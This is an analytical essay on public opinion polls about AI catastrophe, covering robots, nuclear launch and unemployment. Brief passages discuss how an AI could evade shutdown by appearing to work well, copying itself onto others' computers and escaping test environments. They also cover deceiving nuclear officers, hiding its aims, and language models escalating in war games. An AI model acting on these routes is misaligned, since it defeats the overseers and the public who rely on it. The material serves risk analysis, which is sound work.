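The table exaggerates the fall because the surveys asked different questions. Asking for a one-word description encourages a simple noun such as "robot". The question wording published by the Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to name a "type" of AI, which steers them towards products they have used. Only the two German surveys used the same question before and after ChatGPT's release.

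The growing share of robot comparisons in the metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues seems to point the other way. But someone who says AI is *like* a robot may well be thinking of something without a body, such as a chatbot. Comparisons with friends, teachers and assistants also grew, while those with computers and search engines declined, so people seem to have been looking for ways to describe software that talks like a person.

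So the link between AI and robots has probably weakened, at least in the United States. But people may still imagine robots when they think about catastrophe. A person can think of ChatGPT when a pollster mentions AI and of the Terminator when a pollster mentions extinction, and none of these surveys asked about both.

### Are robots the frightening kind of AI?

The usual evidence that people fear robots more than other AI is *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), an Ipsos MORI study commissioned by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Members of the public met for two weekends of discussion, in Birmingham and London, and for evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. They placed several uses of machine learning (programs that learn from data) on a chart of social risk against social value. They rated self-driving cars the riskiest. They tended to rate uses that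 gave the software a physical form as riskier than "virtual" ones, such as tailored marketing and personalised lessons, because they were worried about physical harm.

In *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, Rodriguez attributes this finding to a survey. The project did survey 978 people, but the finding comes from the discussions, so it doesn't show what share of the public felt this way. Rodriguez also quotes Alison Powell of the London School of Economics, who thinks people overlook risks to society as a whole because new technologies are so often presented as personal. This could explain why a robot in the kitchen seemed more alarming than a program used to decide where police patrol.

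The participants' ranking was also fairly sensible, because a car can kill a pedestrian, unlike a badly chosen shoe advert. Medical diagnosis was an exception to the pattern. Participants knew that diagnostic software could make serious mistakes, but they rated the risk as low because they thought the method had proved itself and expected experienced doctors to check the results. So although they were warier of machines with bodies, they understood that software could injure a patient.

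Many people also like robots. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Cheng and colleagues used software to score how warm each metaphor sounded, and the robot comparisons scored as warm on average.

Some surveys don't distinguish fear of robots from fear of AI in general. YouGov's list of extinction threats has a single option for "robots / artificial intelligence", which a person who fears only armed machines and a person who fears only software would both choose. The wording also prompts respondents to think of robots just before they read about AI, so their answers can't show that they were already picturing robots.

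About a quarter of Americans scored high on a well-known measure of fear of "autonomous robots and artificial intelligence", but the measure has a similar problem. It combines two items about robots with two about AI. Kieslich and colleagues object that respondents may have had two completely different things in mind, and they left robots out of their own scale.

### Americans who rejected the extinction warning

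The closest evidence on the belief that AI needs a body comes from people explaining why they disagreed with a warning about AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. A survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For a later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the think tank recruited another 1,101 US adults through the website Prolific, showed them the statement and asked whether they agreed with it and, briefly, why.

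The researchers coded answers only from the 342 people who disagreed. One researcher coded the answers and another reviewed them. An answer could get several codes.

| Code | Typical reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | War, pandemics or climate change matter more | 36% |
| Not extinction | AI won't wipe people out | 23.4% |
| Not yet | AI isn't a threat today | 21.6% |
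| Control | People will stay in charge of AI | 8.8% |
| Benefits | AI will do a lot of good | 8.8% |
| Not capable | AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| Sci-fi | The fear comes from films | 2.9% |
| Not physical | AI has no body to do harm with | 0.6% |

The most common reason was due in large part to the statement's wording, which compares AI with nuclear war and pandemics, a comparison people can easily object to. Some who objected to it were still worried about AI. Younger people named other priorities more often than older people did (43.3% against 27.8%), and the sample's median age was only 30. The researchers didn't weight the results, so the percentages describe these 342 people better than they describe sceptical Americans in general.

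Two people make up the 0.6% at the bottom of the table. One wrote that AI could take over the world only if it had "a physical presence", and the other didn't see how it could make humans extinct "without a physical body".

### What two answers out of 342 can show

Even if the 342 had been a random sample, a count of two would leave a lot of uncertainty. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly for such a rare answer, and here gives a range from −0.2% to 1.4%, although a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

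(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (2/342), n is the number of people (342) and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.2% to 2.1%. The same formula gives 6.2% to 12.2% for "control", the objection that humans will stay in charge, so among people like these, that objection was clearly more common than the objection that AI has no body.

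But the interval is for the share of people who would *write* that AI needs a body, and the share who believe it could be far larger. There would be two mentions if half of the 342 people believed it and one in 85 of those wrote it down, or if only four believed it and half of those wrote it down.

Few people who hold this belief are likely to mention it. People asked for a brief explanation usually give one or two reasons and tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to say. Someone in Britain who says she is too tired to drive to Dublin tonight still knows that the Irish Sea is in the way. Rethink Priorities also coded only what people explicitly wrote, so its totals don't include unstated beliefs.

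Some other answers may depend on the belief that AI needs a body. One person accepted that AI could be used for harm, but called it "not a tool that is used for physical harm or extinction". Another thought AI was only "taking information and rewriting it". Both could be assuming that information alone can't cause physical harm. However, neither mentioned a body, and the second added that AI might become a concern in a few years.

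The study also can't show how many people who are afraid of AI hold the body assumption, because the researchers didn't code the answers of those who agreed with the statement. Someone could believe that AI needs a body and still expect it to kill everyone, because he expects companies to build millions of robots. The assumption determines which developments seem dangerous to him. A video of a robot doing a backflip would frighten him, but news of an AI model breaking into computer networks might not.

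No representative survey appears to have asked people directly whether AI needs a body to do physical harm. The question from Nader and colleagues comes closest, but it was about how people picture AI and not about what AI could do. A better question would describe the system without using the word "robot":

*Imagine an AI system that runs only as software on computers. It has no body and doesn't control any robots. Could it cause people to be physically injured or killed?*

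The answers could be "yes, even if nobody wanted it to", "yes, but only if people used it to cause harm", "no" and "don't know". Respondents would then explain their answer in their own words. A follow-up should ask how many people could die, since someone might accept that software could kill a hospital patient but not a whole city. The pollster could ask a random half of the sample the same questions about an AI system that controls robots instead. The difference between the halves would show how much people's answers depend on the AI having a body.

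### "Just switch it off"

About 30 of the 342 people thought that AI would stay under human control. Most of them believed that AI will follow its instructions because people make it and program it. A smaller number trusted regulation. One person, who admitted not fully understanding AI, asked why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off".

That is a reasonable question about an ordinary chatbot, because the company that runs it can stop it today. The idea of a switch probably appeals for the same reason as the idea of a body. Both suggest one machine, in one place, that a person can walk up to and unplug.

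The off switch is less reassuring if a system can do harm while appearing to work well, because its owners would have no reason to use it. Software can also run in many places at once, so switching off one copy may not be enough. A model that can hack its way out of a test environment, like the ones Samuel Marks mentioned in September, might also be able to leave a copy of itself on a computer without the owner's knowledge. The most capable models need racks of expensive chips, though, which limits where a copy could run unnoticed. And once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on a system, switching it off would itself do damage, so the people in charge may hesitate or disagree.

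The reply that AI does only what people program it to do is weaker. Machine learning programs develop much of their behaviour from data rather than from instructions written line by line. One respondent argued that companies must have exact control because most had managed to filter out illegal or sexual content. That filtering shows that developers can influence what a model does, but not that they can control it exactly.

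### How software without a body can hurt people

Software already affects the physical world in at least three ways. The simplest is through people. An office manager can send a parcel across town by filling in an online form, without ever meeting the courier. An AI system with access to money could do the same, and the courier wouldn't need to know that the customer wasn't human. Software can also persuade people, for example by writing to an employee in his boss's name. If it splits a harmful job into small pieces, each person may see only a harmless errand.

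Software can also act through machinery connected to computers, such as pumps, circuit breakers, factory equipment and cars. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet contained no AI, and it required a great deal of human expertise and preparation, which is evidence that such attacks are hard.

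The third way is through institutions that act on the output of software. Participants in the Royal Society's discussions considered two examples. Police officers go where a crime-prediction program directs them, and they have the power to arrest people. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and no doctor catches the mistake, the patient goes untreated. In both cases, the software can harm people without having a body or any wish to hurt them.

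So the belief that AI needs a body is false as a general rule. But these examples are far less severe than human extinction, and the two people who raised the objection in 2023 were talking about extinction and taking over the world.

### What software would still need from people

A stronger version of their objection is that killing everyone is an enormous physical task, and software would need a lot of equipment and human help to do it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, makes the most careful case for this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

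Vermeer and his colleagues couldn't rule out that AI could cause human extinction, but every route they considered ran into physical obstacles. Humans are numerous and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Even a combination of diseases that killed almost everyone it infected would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Making the planet too hot for humans to survive would take a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which someone would have to manufacture without international monitors stopping it.

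Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing until it was too late, and be able to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. The last requirement would be hard to meet through persuasion alone. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and at present people run the power stations, drive the lorries and replace the broken chips. An AI system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless it had machines to do those jobs.

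These limits don't make AI safe. Vermeer argued in Scientific American that someone could plausibly build a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. The team also looked only at complete extinction, and a catastrophe that killed a billion people, or left everyone alive but powerless, could require much less. The need for human cooperation is a weaker barrier when people don't know what they are helping with. AI's dependence on human workers will also shrink as companies build more capable robots. The robots that matter most for this argument are those that can repair a power station, and they wouldn't need weapons.

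## AI and the launch of nuclear weapons

Governments have already built nuclear weapons, so an AI system could start a nuclear war without a body or a robot army. The story has at least five versions: AI seizes the weapons, a government gives it control of them, it mistakes a false alarm for an attack, a hacker takes control of it, or its advice pushes leaders towards a war they would otherwise have avoided. No survey appears to have measured how many people picture each version.

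| Version | Who or what starts it | Means | Harm | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI seizes the weapons | AI, against its operators' wishes | Missiles under its control | Nuclear war, perhaps meant to kill everyone | Minutes or hours |
| A government hands them over | The leaders who switched the system on | Automatic launch under preset conditions | Nuclear war that no one chose at the time | Years to build, minutes to fire |
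| AI misreads a warning | No one on purpose | Retaliation for an attack that never happened | Nuclear war by mistake | Minutes |
| Someone hacks the system | A government or terrorist group | False warnings or false orders | Whatever the hacker intended, or a wider war | Minutes, after long preparation |
| AI pushes leaders towards war | AI and the leaders who trust it | Bad advice or analysis | Anything from one strike to all-out war | Days or weeks |

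Films have made several versions of this catastrophe familiar. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists three examples: the "Doomsday Machine" in *Dr. Strangelove*, which will explode automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons; the supercomputer in *WarGames*, which mistakes a simulated nuclear war for a real one; and Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Even stories about a machine seizing control can begin with people giving it power over the weapons. Officials give the *WarGames* computer access to the American arsenal before it makes its mistake, and in *Terminator 2* the government removes human decisions from strategic defence before Skynet attacks anyone.

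### What pollsters ask about AI and weapons

American pollsters have often asked about AI and killing in war, but apparently not about AI launching nuclear weapons. The most detailed wording is in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted with 2,200 US adults from 6 to 8 March. The poll included a statement that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and that AI shouldn't make them alone. It also asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" when to kill someone in war, with no human making the final decision.

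| Answer | Human judgement needed | AI weapons may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 55% | 15% |
| Somewhat agree | 20% | 14% |
| Somewhat disagree | 6% | 11% |
| Strongly disagree | 5% | 46% |
| Not sure | 14% | 14% |

The two columns are slightly inconsistent. The numbers who agreed with each item add up to 93 more than the whole sample, so at least 4% of people must have agreed with both. Some may have been thinking of rare exceptions. Others may have been confused by the second item, which is worded as a yes-or-no question but has "agree" and "disagree" as its answers.

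*Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports a poll sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy. The sponsor and the timing probably both affected the results. The poll took place during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons. Respondents who had followed the news were more likely to be thinking of drones than of nuclear missiles.

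A February poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, found similar views. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. It also reports that 54% were very concerned about AI-controlled weapons that choose and fire on targets without human involvement, and 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The question about reliability is the most useful here because unreliability is a reason why things might go wrong.

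Most of the other questions record what people want, but not why. Someone could insist on human control because he pictures a missile launch, worries that a drone might kill the wrong family, or thinks a person should always be held responsible for a death. Opposition to autonomous weapons isn't universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a survey in which 41% of respondents called them very or fairly beneficial.

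From 16 to 19 March, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,500 US adults about the military using AI to analyse military and intelligence data. This question comes closer to the version in which AI pushes leaders towards war. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes "some collective skepticism" about this use. People who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose it. Many of them may distrust AI with any important job and may never have pictured a false missile warning.

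Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to carry out attacks. Such an attack could be a cyberattack on a bank, though, so the figure doesn't measure nuclear fears.

### British experiments on automated launch

The closest thing to a direct question about AI and nuclear launch comes from Britain. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of *Delegating Destruction*, describes three experiments about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All participants read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, and had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some read that Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that Russia's AI would launch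 automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the AI system put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the chance of a mistaken launch while NATO stayed within Putin's limits about 13 points higher. The description of the AI system included a blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement for a second experiment with about 1,060 people, who still thought a mistaken launch was more likely under automation.

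Members of Parliament reacted differently. In October 2024, 117 of them put the risk of a mistaken launch at 28.2% on average with automation and 26.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing such a system would go through. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

When British adults read about an automated launch system, they readily connect it with accidents. But participants in the experiment were told that the system existed, that Putin had switched it on and what would trigger it, so the results don't show how many people would have thought of any of this themselves.

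### Nuclear war and AI on the same list

Nuclear war tops YouGov's lists of extinction causes, and people who picture AI starting that war may choose "nuclear war", "AI" or both. An invented example shows what this does to the percentages. Suppose that 100 people choose from such a list and 66 of them have one of these pictures in mind:

| What they picture | People | Choose only "nuclear war" | Choose only "AI" | Choose both |
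|---|---|---|---|---|
| People start a nuclear war | 46 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| AI starts a nuclear war | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| AI kills everyone in another way | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The pollster would report 56% for nuclear war and 14% for AI. But 20 people expect AI to start the catastrophe, so the poll misses nearly a third of them. If all 12 people in the middle row chose both options, the poll would correctly report 58% and 20%. Adding those figures together would count the 12 twice and give 78%, although only 66 people chose either option.

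The effect could be large in a real poll. In YouGov's 2025 American poll, 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose robots or AI. If only a tenth of those who chose nuclear war pictured AI starting it, they would make up 5.5% of the public, about a third as many as chose AI. The number of people who chose both options wouldn't show how many pictured AI starting a nuclear war, since a person can fear the two separately.

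Open-ended questions have the same weakness. Under Elsey and Moss's rules, "AI launches the nukes" would probably count as AI, but a respondent who pictured the same events and wrote "nuclear war" would count under nuclear weapons. The simplest fix is to ask everyone who names nuclear war what they think would start it.

### Why the picture may come easily to mind

The biggest gap in the usual story of an AI takeover is how a computer program would defeat billions of people. Nuclear weapons fill that gap because they are a well-known means of mass death and work fast enough to explain why people didn't intervene. This may make an AI launching nuclear weapons unusually easy to imagine, though no study seems to have tested whether it does.

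Many Americans are concerned about nuclear weapons regardless of AI. YouGov found that 84% were concerned about North Korea having them and 80% about Russia. In YouGov's 2023 poll, more Americans were concerned about the end of the human race when the question named nuclear weapons. But these results don't show that people connect nuclear weapons with AI, and in Pew Research Center's February survey, few Americans thought first of robots or science fiction when they thought of AI.

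Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, offer the related explanation that threats can have charisma. They borrow the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers treat them as having exceptional powers. Charismatic threats attract more concern, they argue, much as Siberian tigers attract more concern than an endangered mole-rat. Their main example is Skynet. A film can make people worry more about such a threat without giving them any new evidence that it is likely. And if people have only a "finite pool of worry", as the psychologist Elke Weber has proposed, the extra worry about Skynet leaves less for climate change or for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

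Agar and Vilaça's argument is conceptual and includes no survey data, and existing surveys don't support their claim that Skynet crowds out other worries. Elsey and Moss's British respondents named climate change far more often than AI, and the Americans surveyed by Nader and colleagues were much more likely to think that AI could replace jobs than that it could take over the world. Skynet may well dominate journalists' interviews with technology executives, where Agar and Vilaça see its influence, without dominating the public's worries.

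Skynet is also a poor test of how frightening AI is by itself, because it kills most of its victims with nuclear weapons. Those weapons may account for some of its hold on the public imagination.

### How people control a launch now

Agar and Vilaça doubt that a language model could learn America's launch codes, which are very unlikely to appear in the web pages it trains on. But an AI might not need the codes if it could deceive the people who have them. According to Breaking Defense (2025), there is no nuclear "button". The president gives a verbal order, which passes down through a hierarchy of officers, and parts of the system used floppy disks until 2019. To seize the weapons, an AI would have to get a false order past those officers or get their help.

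An AI that started a nuclear war would have to keep running after the war had probably destroyed many power stations and factories. Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, manages this only because it has robots. The war could also kill a vast number of people without causing human extinction.

Most nuclear-armed governments say they won't let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine as having said in some form that humans will stay in control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. But Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January that Russia had made no such pledge, so its position is at best unclear. Most of the public wants humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 96% of the specialists surveyed agreed in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute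 for Security and Technology's survey on AI and national security.

The Soviet Union came close to handing the launch decision to a machine during the Cold War. Its "Dead Hand" system, which may still be active in some form, looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a government might want to go further and let a machine decide. Threatening nuclear war is like a game of chicken, in which a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window is more convincing because he can no longer swerve. Dr. Strangelove makes much the same case for the Doomsday Machine.

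Public and expert ideas of how AI could lead to a nuclear launch are most alike when they involve a misread warning. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and didn't pass it on. AI might reduce such errors by making better use of satellite and radar data. But its designers have almost no real examples of nuclear attack to train it on, and it can be hard to see how an AI system reached a conclusion.

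In *WarGames* the confused computer tries to launch the missiles itself. Specialists worry more about a future officer in Petrov's position, who may trust the machine because it is usually right (a tendency called automation bias) and may have only minutes to decide, or less as missiles get faster. US officers quoted in The War Zone's *How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hope AI will speed up decisions and the delivery of orders, and say that humans will always be "in or at least on the loop". Someone in the loop has to approve an action, while someone on the loop only supervises and can step in. With a few minutes' warning, even a person who has to approve a launch may do little more than confirm what the computer reports.

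Experts also describe the danger of hacking differently from the popular story, in which a hacker fires someone else's missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis, some of them with secret access to the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that access launched a nuclear attack of their own, perhaps because they hoped the other side could no longer hit back.

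### Language models in simulated crises

The newest experiments concern the scenario in which AI pushes leaders towards war. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, and no model ever gave way or withdrew.

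All-out nuclear war happened in three games, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had picked a less extreme step, and a rule simulating accidents escalated that choice to all-out war. Deadlines also changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it escalated and won 75% of the games with one. These deadlines were for winning the contest, which is a different pressure from having ten minutes to judge a radar warning.

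Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 76 written crises, varying the country and the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the simulated accidents, the choice of models and an opponent that was also escalating.

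Inconsistent AI advice may be as worrying for a leader as aggressive advice. When Jensen and colleagues repeated their crisis prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations for 24% of them. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

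Neither study shows that AI would make a war more likely. Payne points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither compared them with people. An earlier study, which both papers cite, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. It offered no nuclear options, so it is still unknown how a model's nuclear advice compares with a general's.

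## Mass unemployment as the catastrophe

In the unemployment pathway, employers replace workers with AI because it costs less, the workers lose their wages, and wider harm follows without anyone attacking anyone. Most Americans and Britons expect these job losses. Far fewer say they will lead to disorder, and pollsters have barely asked about anything worse.

Headlines about AI and jobs tend to run three claims together:

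- AI will reduce the number of jobs.
- AI will make life much worse for most people.
- Job losses will bring society down.

A person could expect far fewer jobs but think the savings will pay for shorter working weeks and earlier retirement. It is also possible to expect most people to be poor and miserable while elections and public services such as rubbish collection continue.

### Fewer jobs

A large majority of Americans expect AI to cut jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, found that 79% thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Only 6% expected more jobs, according to Semafor. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of those surveyed in June expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. CBS News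 (2026) and YouGov polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May without specifying a period, and found that 65% expected fewer jobs and 18% expected more. The polls used different periods and answer options, so the gap between 65% and 79% may not reflect a change in opinion.

These questions don't measure how many jobs people expect to be lost, so someone who expects a 2% fall and someone who expects most office jobs to disappear would both answer "fewer". Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) comes closer to the catastrophic version, because people were asked whether they agreed that job losses would be "widespread" within ten years. About a quarter agreed strongly.

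### Fewer jobs without a worse life

Several surveys asked people about both jobs and something broader. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports Economist/YouGov figures on jobs and the economy. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey that asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to "flourish" and live meaningful lives five years from now.

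| Survey | Expect fewer jobs | Broader harm | Expect fewer jobs but not the broader harm (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 79% | AI does more harm than good: 39% | 40% |
| RealClearPolling (Economist/YouGov) | 63% | Negative effect on the economy: 45% | 18% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 83% | Harder for workers to flourish: 34% | 49% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. Even if everyone who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also expected fewer jobs, they would account for only 39 of the 79 percentage points. So at least 40% of adults expect AI to cut jobs but don't think it does more harm than good. Most of them presumably belong to the 52% who said it does equal amounts of harm and good.

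People are still uneasy about it. In the Elon survey, 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, yet only 34% expected workers to find it harder to flourish, which seems inconsistent. Five years may have seemed too soon for the worst effects, or people may have expected some parts of working life to improve while others got worse. Respondents were gloomier in a September Quinnipiac University poll, where 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, but they could have been thinking of spam and bad customer service rather than jobs.

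People in Britain also worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. There, 69% of the public are worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38% of workers are worried that AI will replace them. In the United States, 53% fear that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, June 2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the British 38%, because the American question covers everyone in the household.

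### How far along the chain people go

The British figures come from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), which covers later steps in the chain than any of the American polls. Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK from 16 to 22 April, and the college published the results in May as the first in a regular series. Separate samples covered young people, university students and employers.

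Most of the public (57%) chose the statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, "leading to widespread unemployment". Only 17% thought it would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 26% didn't know. A similar majority (59%) thought that as AI took over more work, companies would spend the savings on more AI, which would lead to further job losses.

The tracker's next question was what would happen to the economy if AI led to widespread job losses. Half the public said the consequences would be worse than a normal recession, 15% said similar, 10% said better and 25% didn't know. King's College London's news page, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), leaves out the "if" in its opening summary and says that half think AI's impact will be worse than a normal recession. But people who don't expect widespread job losses answered the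 question too. From the published totals, the share who expect both widespread unemployment and something worse than a normal recession could be anywhere from 7% (57 + 50 − 100) to 50%. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, since people who are pessimistic about one are likely to be pessimistic about the other.

Asked to choose between three statements, 22% of people said AI will eliminate jobs "so fast it will cause civil unrest". Another 31% thought it would eliminate jobs, but too slowly to cause unrest, and 16% thought new jobs would appear fast enough for society to adapt. The remaining 31% didn't know. Among those who expected job losses, about four in ten (22 of 53) expected unrest. Students were more likely than the general public to expect unrest (34%), and employers were less likely (10%).

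The wording makes unrest depend on the speed of job losses, which is sensible, because a country can probably absorb losses over 40 years that would cause riots if they happened in four. But in the same survey, 56% thought it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a prediction that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in 2025 and has since softened. Most of those people, at least 34% of the public, therefore didn't predict unrest despite expecting rapid losses.

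Putting the British and American results together gives a rough picture of the whole chain:

| Step | What people were asked | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment | 57% (UK) | King's College London |
| Lost income | Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | 68% (US) | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
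| Lost purpose | If AI makes work less meaningful, people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity | 65% (US) | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Unrest | AI will eliminate jobs so fast it will cause civil unrest | 22% (UK) | King's College London |
| Collapse | No poll found | Unknown | |
| Rule by a few owners | The economic benefits will mainly go to wealthy investors and large companies | 65% (UK) | King's College London |

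The shares come from two countries and from different kinds of questions, so they can't be read as a single group shrinking from one question to the next. The question about income is about badly paid work, so it doesn't measure whether people expect the unemployed to go hungry. The answers to the question about purpose are conditional, because the question contains an "if".

Still, the fall at "unrest" is large, and unrest is well short of collapse. The riots in English cities in August 2011 were civil unrest, but they lasted less than a week and the government carried on. Some people do expect collapse, like the man in YouGov's AI-led interviews who predicted "collapse in society", but nobody seems to have counted them.

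### Why a guaranteed income wouldn't settle it

Surveys suggest that people fear losing more than their wages, and that government payments large enough for everyone to live on would not remove most of the fear. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. He reports that even among the groups keenest on the idea, fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their own interests would be a good thing. More people believed that jobs provide dignity and purpose, and they preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income.

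TIME (2026) reported a similar preference in a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, in which 52% would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% in one with guaranteed income. The survey averaged only about 17 people per country, too few to learn much about any single country.

Another explanation for these answers is that people don't trust anyone to keep paying a basic income. Workers can bargain over their wages, whereas a future government could cut a basic income. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge told TIME that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in an AI economy giving them a stable income. In the Elon survey, only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI significantly affected their jobs. But purpose matters too, since 70% of workers in the same survey called paid work extremely or very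 important to their sense of meaning. A job guarantee offers both income and purpose, so a preference for it can't show which people would miss more.

### Rule by a few owners

The chain can also end with society intact but controlled by a small number of people. Many people believe parts of this version. Only 7% of the British public thought that AI's economic benefits would be shared fairly. In the May poll by CBS News, 78% of Americans said AI companies were trying to replace human workers with AI, and the same share said the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Most also said the companies were trying to make tasks easier and to advance science and medicine. People on the right also make this complaint. One Republican woman quoted in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* called AI "a blessing and a curse" and said the savings mustn't "concentrate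 in a few hands".

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) goes further and says voters see AI as a new tool of an economy already rigged for the elite. It found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for displaced workers. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the report is a Democratic Party messaging document, and points to the report's last slide, on finding the rhetoric about AI that most increases support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be wary of the report's account of a single "unified threat", but a weaker reason to doubt that people worry about the lack of a plan, which fits Elon University's findings.

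None of these results shows that people expect the owners of AI to rule. Wealthy investors already receive a large share of the gains from many industries, and this is not usually seen as the end of self-government. For the owners' version to count as a catastrophe, the owners would have to turn their wealth into power that nobody else could take back, and the polls did not include questions about that.

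### Rejecting the hopeful version

In November, Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Most also wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%) and viewed a future run by AI negatively (67%), and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

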